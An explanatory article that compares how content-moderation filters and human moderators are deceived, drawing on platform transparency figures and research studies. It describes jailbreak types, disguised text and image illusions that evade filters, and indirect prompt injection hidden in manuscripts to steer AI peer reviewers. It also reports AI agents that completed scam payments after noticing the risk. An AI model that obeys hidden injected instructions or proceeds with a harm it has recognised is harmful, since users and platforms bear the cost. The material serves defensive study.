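# Do the tricks that fool language model filters also fool human content moderators?

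## How platforms review content with models and people

Content moderation means deciding whether posts, comments, videos, advertisements and accounts on an online platform break its rules. Large platforms split the work between people and software. A content moderator is a person the platform pays or appoints to make these decisions. A filter is a model that labels content as allowed or not allowed. It can range from a small classifier trained on one rule to a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that works from the written policy.

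Determined users can deceive both filters and human moderators. Filter evasion means changing harmful content so that a filter labels it harmless. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce or do what its developers trained it to refuse. Social engineering is the older practice of deceiving or pressuring people into giving access, information or approval. Platforms often rely on moderators to catch what filters miss, and the reverse, so it matters whether the same trick works on both. How far platforms can rely on this depends partly on how filters and moderators divide the work, and partly on how often each makes mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them.

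### One post, from upload to appeal

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), required by the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), describes three automated checks on posts, such as a photo with a caption. First, software limits how fast an account can post, which stops bots. Second, it compares the photo and text with material that Meta has already found in violation, and normally removes exact or near-exact copies. Third, filters estimate how likely the post is to violate each policy. That estimate, often called a confidence score, helps determine whether Meta leaves the post alone, demotes it (so fewer people see it), removes it, or escalates it (passes it to a human reviewer).

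In the simplest design, a model scores how likely a post is to violate the rules, and the platform removes posts with high scores, publishes those with low scores, and sends the uncertain ones to people. Meta's software also considers severity and how fast a post is spreading when it picks items for review, so a doubtful post with a small audience may wait while moderators deal with a suicide threat or a viral clip. An ordinary post usually stays visible while it waits, but Meta reviews advertisements before publication and holds their distribution for 24 hours.

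A post that the filter passes can still reach a moderator if another user reports it. The moderator decides whether the post violates a policy and, if so, marks which one. Meta then trains its filters on those labels, so posts using a trick that reliably fools moderators could end up in the training data labeled as harmless.

After a platform decides what to do with a post, the person who posted it can appeal a removal, and a user who reported it can appeal a decision to leave it up. In the first half of 2025, Meta received about 2.25 million complaints in the EU about ordinary posts and other unpaid content it had removed from Facebook. It restored some 786,000 items, equal to 35% of the complaints. Users who had reported content contested 1.94 million decisions to leave it up, and Meta reversed about 10% of those decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports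 that users across all platforms in the EU contested 165 million decisions in the law's first two years and won around 30% of the time.

How much of this a person reviews depends heavily on the type of violation. Automation accounted for 81% of the 23.8 million removals of unpaid content from Facebook in the EU in that half-year, but the share was 99% for spam, 15% for bullying and harassment, and 11% for violence and incitement. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that automated systems decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires human review, and that human effort has moved from deciding cases to measuring quality. Facebook's counts for early 2025 fit that description for spam but not for violence and incitement.

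### What the moderator sees and what the filter receives

A moderator typically works from a screen with the item, the relevant policy and some tools. Meta's reviewers, for example, may have software that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, and pop-up notes that explain what certain words mean. They usually see little of the surrounding conversation or the account's history, and they have a target for how quickly to decide. This lack of context can make abuse harder to spot. Meta (2026) describes an account takeover that its newer AI detected from a login at a new location, a password change and edits to the profile. Each event alone would have looked harmless to a human reviewer.

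A language model used as a filter works only from the input the platform gives it, which may leave out things a person would see on the screen. Software first splits the text into tokens, short strings of characters that the model handles as numbers, and converts any images into numbers as well. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) describe such an input for video in unusual detail. They gave each model the title, the description, the thumbnail image and a machine-made transcript of the speech. Google's Gemini models also received the video file, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama received one still frame from each distinct shot. The model then answered yes-or-no questions about the policy, such as whether the video featured alcohol, and a single yes put the video in the risky category.

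On videos about death, injury and war, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.75 out of 1 from text alone and 0.89 with the video added. The score combines two types of error, which the next paragraphs define. Adding video frames did not improve GPT-4o's score in that category.

### Two kinds of error

A miss is harmful content that a reviewer judges harmless. A false alarm is harmless content that a reviewer judges harmful. Suppose 10,000 posts arrive, of which 100 break the rules, and the review system removes 80 (the counts are invented):

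| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 72 | 28 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 8 (false alarms) | 9,892 | 9,900 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. Recall is the share of violations that the system caught, here 72 out of 100, or 72%. A system that removed only ten posts, nine of them correctly, would also have 90% precision, but its recall would be 9%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, would still be above 99%, because nearly everything on the platform is harmless and the system left nearly everything alone. Recall is the most relevant measure for studying deception, because a successful trick makes the system miss a violation it would otherwise have caught.

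### Ordinary error rates

Platforms publish much more about precision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures, with more than 90% of removals correct on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was a false alarm, although wrongly removed items made up less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a software bug more than doubled false alarms for a brief period in late 2025. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

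These figures combine decisions by filters and moderators, so an outsider cannot tell which of them made the mistakes. They also don't measure how many violations Meta misses. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff relabel a sample of content the company has already acted on, which excludes violating posts that stayed up. Meta could therefore report the same 90% whether it missed half of all violations or nearly all of them.

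Meta's regular estimates of prevalence, the share of viewed content that breaks the rules, come closer to measuring how much moderation misses. The prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook was 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But prevalence can be low even if moderation misses a large share of violations, when few people post them. The estimates also depend on how human reviewers label content. Meta attributed a rise in measured nudity and violence in late 2025 largely to changes in reviewer training.

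Appeals can establish only a minimum number of false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform admits a false alarm whenever it reverses a removal on the original evidence, so the true number is at least the number of reversals, even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. Similarly, the posts that Meta first leaves up and later takes down give a minimum number of misses. Meta later restored 4.1% of the content that automation had acted on across Facebook and Instagram in the EU in the first half of 2025. Compared with a false alarm rate of around 10%, this suggests that many wrong removals are never reversed, though the two figures cover different periods, places and kinds of item.

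Platforms' decisions look worse when an independent body reviews disputed cases. Appeals Centre Europe hears users' disputes with platforms under the DSA, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of cases. Where it could examine the content, it disagreed with 52% of removals and 63% of more than 2,100 decisions to leave content up, most of which concerned hate speech. These figures aren't error rates, since users bring the cases they think they can win and the platforms supplied the content in only a minority of them. But they do show that violating content can stay up even after a user complains.

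Figures that separate human error from automated error barely exist. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, notes that the DSA's accuracy requirement covers automated systems only. There is no matching duty to publish the precision or recall of moderators. For the automated half, platforms have since had to fill in a common template, and Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected what eight of them reported for the second half of 2025:

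| Automated moderation | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

It would be a mistake to rank the platforms by these figures, because they evidently measure different things. Taken at face value, they would mean that Facebook's filters miss almost half of all violations and YouTube's miss practically all of them. TikTok's 93.8% also appears in Social Media Today as the share of violating content on which automation acted without human review. If TikTok counted only the violations it found, the figure leaves out any post that fooled both its filter and its moderators.

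A little arithmetic supports the suspicion. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, then the share of violating items in the pool that a platform measured must be

v = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

since the numerator is the overall error rate, and the two terms below are the misses and false alarms per violating item. For YouTube's user content v is about 1%, which is believable for a large platform. For X it is about 75% and for TikTok about 96%, so those companies must have measured pools that consisted mostly of violations. For Snapchat v exceeds 100%, which is impossible: its three numbers cannot describe a single set of decisions. The law leaves room for this, as Agarwal and colleagues observe, because it never defines what a platform should compute accuracy from. Facebook's 52% is probably the most informative entry in the table, if only because it is unflattering and comes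 with an accuracy figure that fits a pool of mostly harmless posts.

These figures also aren't quite error rates without an attacker, because some people on live platforms are always trying to get past review, and the totals include their successes and failures.

### The shift toward models

In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors for content enforcement and more on advanced AI. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one such vendor and describes the new tools as built on large language models. People are to keep the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Among the work Meta considers better suited to AI are areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams. Those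 are exactly the areas where people have most reason to invent tricks. (The same announcement launched an AI assistant for account support.)

Meta bases its case on early tests in which its AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If both reviewed the same material, the teams must have caught at most half of the violations. Meta ran these tests itself and published neither the sample sizes nor what it counted as a mistake. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only once it consistently does better than current methods. Meta does not say whether the comparison includes content that someone has disguised on purpose.

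TikTok also has fewer human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738, and 94.1% of its removals are automated, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026).

The study by Levi and colleagues describes its method more openly, and in it people did better than models. The researchers, at the advertising technology company Zefr, had professional reviewers and six models sort 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram for brand safety, that is, whether an advertiser would want to appear next to a video. The categories were drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The reviewers scored 0.98 and the best models 0.91 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

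Nearly all of that gap came from false alarms. Gemini 2.0 Flash had about the same recall as the reviewers (0.98 against 0.97), but its precision was 0.84 and theirs was 0.98. On death, injury and conflict, GPT-4o instead missed more than a third of the risky videos. The reviewers cost $974, while the two best models cost $56 and $28.

The human score is somewhat suspect because it came from a senior colleague who checked a sample of the reviewers' decisions, which is an easier test than an independent second opinion. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind those available in late 2026. The set of videos was also unlike a real platform's, since 55% of them were risky. The published scores imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged roughly 23% of the safe videos and the reviewers about 2%. If only one video in a hundred were risky and those rates held, about one in 24 of the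 model's flags would be right, compared with nearly three in ten of the reviewers'. Safe videos in general are probably easier to recognise than the ones in this set, so the true figures would be better for both.

The models and the human reviewers made different mistakes on two videos that nobody had designed to deceive anyone. All six models put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs category, apparently because of the word "addiction", and the human reviewer did not. All six correctly placed a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, under death and injury, while the first human reviewer passed it as safe.

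## What it means for the same trick to fool both

People and models also make mistakes on ordinary posts, as they did with the caffeine and Dexter videos, so an error on a deceptive post may have a cause other than the deception. A trick fools a reviewer only if it causes an error that the reviewer would not otherwise have made.

### Three ways of being fooled

In a perception error, the person or model misses the harmful content, for example because someone has spelled a slur with unusual characters. In a judgment error, they read the content correctly but decide it is acceptable, for instance by mistaking a real threat for a joke. In a compliance error, they recognise that a request is harmful and grant it anyway, perhaps because the sender is insistent or claims authority.

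In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate perception from judgment in 12 language models that moderated Chinese posts with visually altered characters. Each model had to write down the characters it saw, the message it recovered from them and its verdict. The first error was in the characters in 17–34% of answers, in the message in 10–15% and in the verdict in 27–39%, depending on how strictly the researchers compared the texts. Many of the wrong verdicts probably had little to do with the altered characters, since the models agreed with the reference labels on only about 65% of the unaltered posts in a balanced subset.

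Compliance errors are harder to observe, because a chatbot that answers a harmful request may or may not have registered the harm. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for the difference inside small open models. They averaged a model's internal activity over 300 harmful requests, did the same for 300 harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a signal of harmfulness. They derived a separate signal of refusal from a slightly later point in the input. They then measured both signals during successful jailbreaks:

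- When the attacker gave the model a persona to play, the harmfulness signal stayed high but the refusal signal dropped, as one would expect of a compliance error.
- When the attacker reworded the request, the harmfulness signal dropped, which looks more like a judgment error.
- When the attacker disguised the request as computer code, both signals dropped.

The signals are statistical proxies for recognition and refusal, and the detailed results come from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. Still, the results suggest that "jailbreak" covers at least two different failures, and a person might be prone to only one of them.

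### Classifying and acting

The target's job matters as much as whether the target is a person or a model:

| | Classifies content | Acts on a request |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Filter | Chatbot or AI agent |
| Person | Content moderator | Customer support agent |

In a jailbreak, the attacker usually addresses the chatbot to get it to write or do something. A moderator usually reads a message addressed to someone else and only has to decide whether it may stay up. Comparing a jailbreak's success rate with moderators' error rate therefore changes both the reader and the task, so any difference could come from the task rather than from how models and people read.

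In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how much a model's response to a scam can depend on the task it is given. They rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and had six models use a browser to carry out ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. Separately, they asked the same models whether each site was a scam. The models identified 97% of the scams when asked, but stopped and warned the user in only 75% of the tasks. In 22% of the tasks, they completed the scam's final step, such as making a payment.

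Models that recognised more scam sites didn't always fall for fewer of them during tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98% of the sites and fell for 35%, while Claude Haiku 5.5 recognised 88% and fell for 18%.

In 45% of the runs in which a scam succeeded, the model had mentioned a risk specific to that site before going ahead. These failures look like compliance errors, though some may be errors of judgment, because the models often described a strange fee accurately and then treated it as a normal step in the transaction. When models raised a concern but went ahead, they most often cited the user's request as the reason.

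Asking "is this a scam?" is itself a warning, which complicates the comparison. When the researchers added a one-sentence caution about scams to the task, three of the models stopped and warned the user 25 percentage points more often. That increase is about as large as the gap between classifying and acting, so much of the gap may come from whether the model has been told to look for fraud. The two columns of the table differ in the same way, since moderators and filters constantly look for violations, whereas chatbots and support agents are mostly there to help.

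People can also behave very differently from how they expect to. In a hospital experiment from 1966, 21 of 22 nurses set out to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug because an unknown caller claimed to be a doctor. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse. (In a later experiment with a familiar drug, where nurses could consult each other, only 2 of 18 were prepared to comply.)

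An attack can also make a filter built on a language model act like a chatbot. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters and found two that sometimes produced harmful content instead of labeling it. This failure has no close equivalent in human moderators.

### One message, four recipients

Suppose someone asks for another user's home address and falsely claims to be a police officer. The same message goes to a chatbot, a filter, a moderator and a support agent.

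The chatbot has access to customer records. It is fooled if it gives out the address. If it calls the sender "officer" but withholds the address, the false credential has not worked.

The filter only labels the message, so it is fooled if the claimed credential leads it to label a forbidden request as allowed. The correct label depends on the filter's instructions. *Conf-Guard* (2026) reproduces the instructions for WildGuard, a filter for chatbot conversations. WildGuard has to label separately whether the user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused, and whether the chatbot's response is harmful. It could correctly mark the request as harmful and still miss a harmful response.

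The moderator sees the message as an item in a queue. The sender isn't talking to the moderator or pressuring them, and the moderator has no address to give. The moderator is fooled if they leave the message up because they believe a police officer wrote it. But if the policy bans such requests no matter who makes them, the moderator can believe the lie and still correctly take the message down.

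The support agent can open the account and has a caller waiting. Like the chatbot, the agent is fooled if they disclose the address. An agent who doubts the caller but gives in has made a compliance error, while a moderator with the same doubts can remove the message. The agent may also have a defense that the filter lacks, such as calling the police station back.

Mistakes also have different consequences. If the filter or the moderator makes one, the message reaches its intended recipient, who may still refuse, whereas a mistake by the chatbot or the support agent gives the attacker the address. A 10% failure rate would therefore be much worse for the support agent than for the moderator.

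### What a fair test holds fixed

Researchers comparing a filter with a moderator, or a chatbot with a support agent, should give both the same items, policy, context, time and number of attempts. They should also give both the same harmless items as controls.

The test items should be new to both the filter and the moderators. The most accurate filter in Young's study classified 91% of prompts from public benchmarks correctly, but only 34% of new ones. One likely explanation is that its training data included the public prompts or similar ones. A person reading those prompts for the first time would not have that advantage.

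If the filter and the human moderator apply different policies, an ordinary disagreement can look as if one of them was fooled. Even people using the same categories often disagree. Two annotators who independently labeled the posts for Wang and colleagues scored 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers had to reconcile the labels afterwards. Comparing each altered post with its original helps, because a disagreement about policy should affect both versions.

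Context includes the form in which a reviewer receives an item. *SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI agents on shopping sites modified to include dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they did not intend. The three agents that received both the page's code and a screenshot avoided 93–100% of the deceptive pop-ups, while the two that received only a screenshot avoided 66%. The screenshot-only agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, avoiding 84% compared with 45–69% for the others. Both groups included an agent running Claude Sonnet 4, so a model's results can depend heavily on the software around it.

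Time matters because moderators work to a target pace, while a volunteer may be able to spend minutes on one post. Models can also rush. In Wu and colleagues' study, the deceived agents typically took only two actions between when the decisive warning sign first appeared and the final step, and they opened a page such as the terms or the reviews in only 13 of 492 cases.

An attacker who can revise a blocked post and try again has a large advantage. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoHarmBench* that single-attempt tests substantially understate how vulnerable filters are. If researchers give the attacker twelve attempts against a filter and one against a moderator, the filter will look worse even if the two are equally easy to fool.

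Harmless controls are necessary because a reviewer who flags everything is never fooled. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, make a related point about platforms: a single summary figure hides whether they remove too much or too little. One simple remedy is to subtract the false alarm rate F from recall, which is one minus the miss rate M:

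separation = (1 − M) − F

A reviewer who misses 20% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts has a separation score of 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A reviewer who flags everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one who flags nothing scores 0 − 0 = 0. In Wang and colleagues' study, altering the characters raised misses by 6.1 percentage points and false alarms by 4.7, so separation fell by 10.8 points. The models had become worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, not just more lenient. A test without harmless controls would have measured only the rise in misses, which was about half of that drop.

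The harmless controls need to contain the trick too. If only harmful posts have altered characters, a reviewer can score perfectly by flagging odd spelling, without understanding the posts. Wu and colleagues included 53 legitimate websites, but some fake trust signals, such as invented seals, appeared only on the scam sites. Nearly half of the runs that counted as detecting a scam ended before the decisive evidence was on the screen. Some of those early stops may have reflected good judgment, and others general wariness.

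### Studies that test people and models on the same material

Most studies of attacks on filters don't test people. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers have evaluated earlier attacks mainly by how models behave. They showed typographically disguised text to volunteers as well as to thirteen filters.

Where people do take part, they often supply the correct answers. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, scored filters against labels from human annotators. Such a test can't detect a trick that fools people, because if a post deceives the annotators, a filter that classifies it correctly is marked wrong. Jian and colleagues employed five professional moderation experts to label the posts and explain the tricks, not to test whether the tricks fooled them. The posts had already slipped past a platform's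 moderation before users reported them, so the experts knew what kind of material they were looking at. Wang and colleagues did test two people, who identified 99% of the altered characters. That is good evidence against a perception error, but the two people saw only single characters and didn't have to judge a post.

The closest match between people and models comes from shopping. Guo and colleagues gave 29 people tasks from the same set as the five agents, with the same dark patterns on the same live websites. The people avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the agents avoided 62–68%. Both did badly when information was hidden, such as a fee that appears only after a click; people avoided 18% of these patterns and agents 8–15%. Both almost always resisted a button that was merely more prominent than the alternative.

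This is reasonable evidence that people and agents share a vulnerability when they act. It doesn't establish that they are equally vulnerable, because a study with 29 participants could easily miss a moderate difference. Every task also contained a dark pattern, so the study could not measure how often people or agents would reject an honest offer.

A similar study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), Cuvin, Zhu and Yang had 200 people complete 1,600 tasks on websites with dark patterns. The patterns worked on agents in more than 70% of tasks and on people in 31–33%, almost the same human rate that Guo and colleagues found. The agent rates in the two studies differ by a factor of about two, so whether agents look "as gullible as people" seems to depend mostly on which agents and websites the researchers choose. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants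 faced manipulative interfaces both alone and while supervising an agent, a design closer to mixed review.

None of these studies gave working moderators and filters the same deceptive posts under the same policy. The comparison by Levi and colleagues used professional reviewers, a shared set of videos and harmless controls, but no deliberate tricks.

### Volunteers as stand-ins for moderators

Volunteers in an experiment may be easier or harder to fool than moderators. A moderator knows the policy, has seen many earlier tricks and may have software that explains coded terms, all of which should make them harder to fool. But a moderator also works for hours at a set pace, and most items in the queue may be harmless, while a volunteer typically works for less than an hour and may see a deceptive item in every task.

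Some volunteers are also easier to fool than others. Guo and colleagues' participants had a median age of 25, were well educated and shopped online at least weekly. The researchers review earlier experiments in which dark patterns worked better on less educated people and false urgency had more effect on older shoppers. Several participants said they had learned to resist particular designs through repeated exposure. If exposure does help shoppers resist, it probably helps people who review deceptive posts for a living even more.

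How well volunteers stand in for moderators depends on the type of error. They are probably decent substitutes in tests of perception, since both groups see distorted letters in the same way if they know the language. They are much weaker substitutes in tests of judgment, because the right answer depends on a policy that the volunteers may have read for the first time that day. In tests of compliance, the better comparison is with support staff, but a volunteer who gives away a fictional customer's address doesn't risk losing a job or endangering a real person.

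## Content that people and models see differently

A moderator and a text filter can receive different information from the same post. The moderator sees the size, colour and position of letters on a screen. The filter receives a sequence of tokens, which usually leaves out those visual details but may include text that the screen doesn't show. Some people exploit the missing visual information to get harmful posts past filters, while others use hidden text to give models instructions that no person will notice.

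### How stored text becomes a page

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers, one for each character. To display the text, software looks up the shape for each number in a font, then arranges the shapes according to separate instructions about size, colour and layout. A text filter typically skips these steps and receives only tokens made from the characters.

The way text is displayed adds information to the words. Suppose a hotel review has five words in large red type. A reader will notice them and may read them together as a separate message, even if other words come between them. If the platform passes only the characters to the filter, those five words are no more prominent than the rest of the review.

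Some text is also invisible to people when displayed, such as white text on a white page or characters with no visible shape. It remains in the stored content, and a model may process it like any other text.

Characters that look the same can also be stored as different numbers. The Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart, for example, have the same shape in most fonts. If someone swaps one for the other, a reader won't notice. The model may have a single token for the usual spelling of a common word, but after the swap it receives several unfamiliar fragments.

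### Text that people can read and filters miss

To compare human readers and filters, Yang and colleagues hid short harmful phrases in favourable reviews of hotels, films and other products, and used emphasis and layout to help readers notice them. They produced 108 formats by varying how they split each phrase, where they put the pieces and how they styled them.

In the first round, 120 people compared the formats in pairs and chose the one that made the harmful phrase easier to recognise. The researchers kept the 21 that did best. In the second round, 250 other people each read 21 reviews on a phone, reported whether they had found anything harmful, and typed out the words. Some participants who said they had recognised the whole phrase typed only a rude word or two, while others who reported seeing part of it typed all of it. After correcting for these mismatches, the researchers found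 that readers recognised the phrase 72–92% of the time, depending on the format, and 80% on average.

The team evaluated thirteen moderation systems from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. For the format that 92% of readers recognised, they published results for ten of these systems in five categories: hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults. The systems caught 45–100% of the undisguised phrases, depending on the system and category, but none caught more than 17% of the disguised phrases in any category. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 89–100% to 2–4%, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught none of the disguised phrases.

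When the attacker could try up to three formats for each phrase and stop at the first that passed, detection fell below 1%. In the survey, at least 86% of readers had recognised each of the formats used, but that figure doesn't measure how many would recognise the particular posts that got through.

On the separation measure introduced earlier (recall minus the false alarm rate), readers score about 0.92 − 0.03 = 0.89 for the best format. The false alarm rate comes from two further surveys, in which about 120 people each judged only harmless text and wrongly flagged 2.7% and 3.4% of it. Even with no false alarms, none of the ten filters could score above 0.17 in any category.

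It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the visual cues. On Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, mixing the harmful phrase into harmless text evaded detection about 70% of the time, and adding the visual cues raised that to 99%. Much of that filter's failure therefore came from diluting the harmful words with harmless ones. The visual cues may matter more to the attacker for making sure people still get the message. However, all 108 formats included some styling, so the study doesn't show how many readers would have found the phrase without it.

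Conventional attacks, which misspell or replace words, did much worse against the larger models. They evaded GPT-4o 8–10% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 5–8%, but got past ShieldGemma 2B, a small Google filter, 62% of the time. Large models apparently handle misspelled words well but have trouble with phrases whose words are scattered.

Newer filters weren't always more robust. The researchers separately tested four older classifiers based on BERT, a small language model that Google introduced in 2018, or on its relatives. These caught only 60–69% of the plain phrases, but they caught 15–20% of the disguised ones, which was more than nearly all of the newer systems caught.

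The human results probably overstate what a moderator would catch. The surveys asked participants to look for harmful language. Participants also had time, as the second survey took 17–25 minutes for 31 questions, or more than half a minute each, and the researchers excluded people who consistently answered within two or three seconds. Even under these conditions, readers missed about one phrase in five on average. Moderators may also never see a post that the filter confidently passes.

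People couldn't read some of the original 108 formats either. Formats that replaced letters with blanks mostly came last in the first round, and the researchers dropped them. The 92% and 17% figures therefore describe disguises chosen because people could read them. An attacker would want readable disguises too, but the figures don't describe visual disguises in general.

Several of the models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash among them, are also generations behind the leading models of late 2026, and the study offers no evidence about those newer models. Yang and colleagues doubt there is a simple fix. The effect of warning a model about the trick in its prompt depended on the exact wording and didn't generalise well. Stripping colours and other styling from posts would rule out most of the formats, but one that would remain was recognisable to about 80% of readers.

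Simpler changes can defeat some filters in daily use. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, which streamers on the live video platform Twitch use to screen their chat. The researchers posted more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets in channels that only they could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful comments. It missed about 94% in two datasets made up largely of hate without slurs.

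Three smaller experiments suggest why. First, the researchers took 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur. AutoMod flagged all of them. Next, they wrote sentences that used sensitive words in educational or empowering ways, which Twitch's guidelines allow. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Finally, they took 50 sensitive phrases that AutoMod always caught and made small changes to the spelling, spacing or punctuation. Detection fell to as low as 4%, depending on the type of change, although AutoMod still recognised a few notorious slurs after almost every type of change.

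AutoMod apparently depends heavily on recognising particular words. Only the last experiment is about perception. When AutoMod misses hate without slurs, every word is spelled normally, so the failure is one of judgment (coded language, a related problem, has its own literature). The researchers didn't test whether people could still read the altered phrases. It is safe to assume they could read a phrase with an extra space, and probably one with a single changed character, given how well the two readers in Wang and colleagues' study did. The assumption is weaker for a word written backwards, which the researchers also tried.

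AutoMod is also not typical of what filters can do. When Shukla and colleagues gave seven open language models Twitch's guidelines, the models caught roughly 70–85% of the hateful comments without any special training. The audit ended in January 2025, so Twitch may have improved AutoMod since.

### Messages hidden in pictures

A filter that receives the whole image can still miss what a person sees in it. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies AI-generated pictures that work as optical illusions. Up close, such a picture shows a forest or a city street, but from further away or at a smaller size, the same shapes form a slur or an extremist symbol. The researchers generated 1,860 pictures from 62 hateful messages, and three annotators judged by majority vote that 1,571 of the pictures contained the message.

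Six image classifiers caught at most 21% of the hidden slurs and 25% of the hidden symbols. Nine vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, caught at most 10%. Chain-of-thought prompts, which guided the models through the image step by step before they answered, helped only slightly.

These pictures fooled people too, though less often. The annotators spotted the message immediately in 1,031 pictures but found it in the other 540 only after blurring or shrinking them. They initially missed 59% of the slurs. The annotators were members of the research team and knew the list of possible messages, so a moderator without that list would probably miss more. But the models did badly even on the pictures the annotators had read at once, with GPT-4o flagging about 5% of them.

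When the same slurs and symbols were shown openly, GPT-4o flagged all of them, so hiding the message clearly explains its worse results on the illusions. OpenAI's dedicated moderation model flagged only 4% of the openly displayed slurs and 3% of the symbols, so its near-total failure on the illusions is weak evidence about the effect of hiding the message.

The researchers also asked the vision-language models to name the hidden message, and repeated the test with hidden digits. No model identified even 10% of the digits. Because digits are harmless, this suggests that the models failed to see the hidden content rather than misjudged it.

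Qu and colleagues trace the problem to the image encoder, the part of the model that converts a picture into numbers. Many open models use an encoder called CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet, and captions mostly describe the obvious scene. The researchers found that CLIP produced similar numbers for pictures of the same scene, whatever message was hidden in them. A person can step back or squint to find the message, but CLIP produces one fixed set of numbers for each picture. The researchers couldn't inspect the encoders of commercial models such as GPT-4o, so the explanation is still a guess for those models.

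Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, found a similar gap with more recent models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They made more than 4,500 posts in which a picture supplies the missing word of a harmful sentence. Most of the models read the word almost perfectly in black text on a white background. When objects such as shells spelled it out, recognition fell by 9–44%. When the word was formed only by the arrangement of people and things in the scene, the best model recognised it 2.1% of the time.

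Four people who knew that the pictures contained words found 96–98% of them. The 114 people who weren't told this are more relevant to moderation. They judged whether six posts were harmful and were right 64–89% of the time, depending on the type of picture and the device. All six posts were harmful, so the study didn't measure how often they would flag harmless ones.

Participants on phones did better than those on desktop computers, especially when the word consisted of subtle changes in brightness (89% versus 68%). This may be because the overall pattern is easier to see in a small picture. If so, a moderator at a large monitor could miss a word that users can easily see on their phones. But only 17 people used a desktop computer, so the difference is uncertain.

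### Instructions that only the model reads

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the document it is judging as parts of the same input, so a sentence inside the document can work as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A moderator who reads "approve this post" inside a post will find it odd or funny, but a model may follow it. If the author makes the sentence invisible on the page, the moderator won't know it's there.

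The best-documented case comes from academic peer review, which resembles moderation in that a reviewer reads a submission, applies published criteria and recommends accepting or rejecting it. Some reviewers now hand part of this work to a chatbot, often against the rules. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, using white text or microscopic type. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identifies 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three outlined the whole review, with strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention.

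Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites but regards the count of 18 as a minimum. An author could include the instruction in the version sent to reviewers and delete it before making the paper public.

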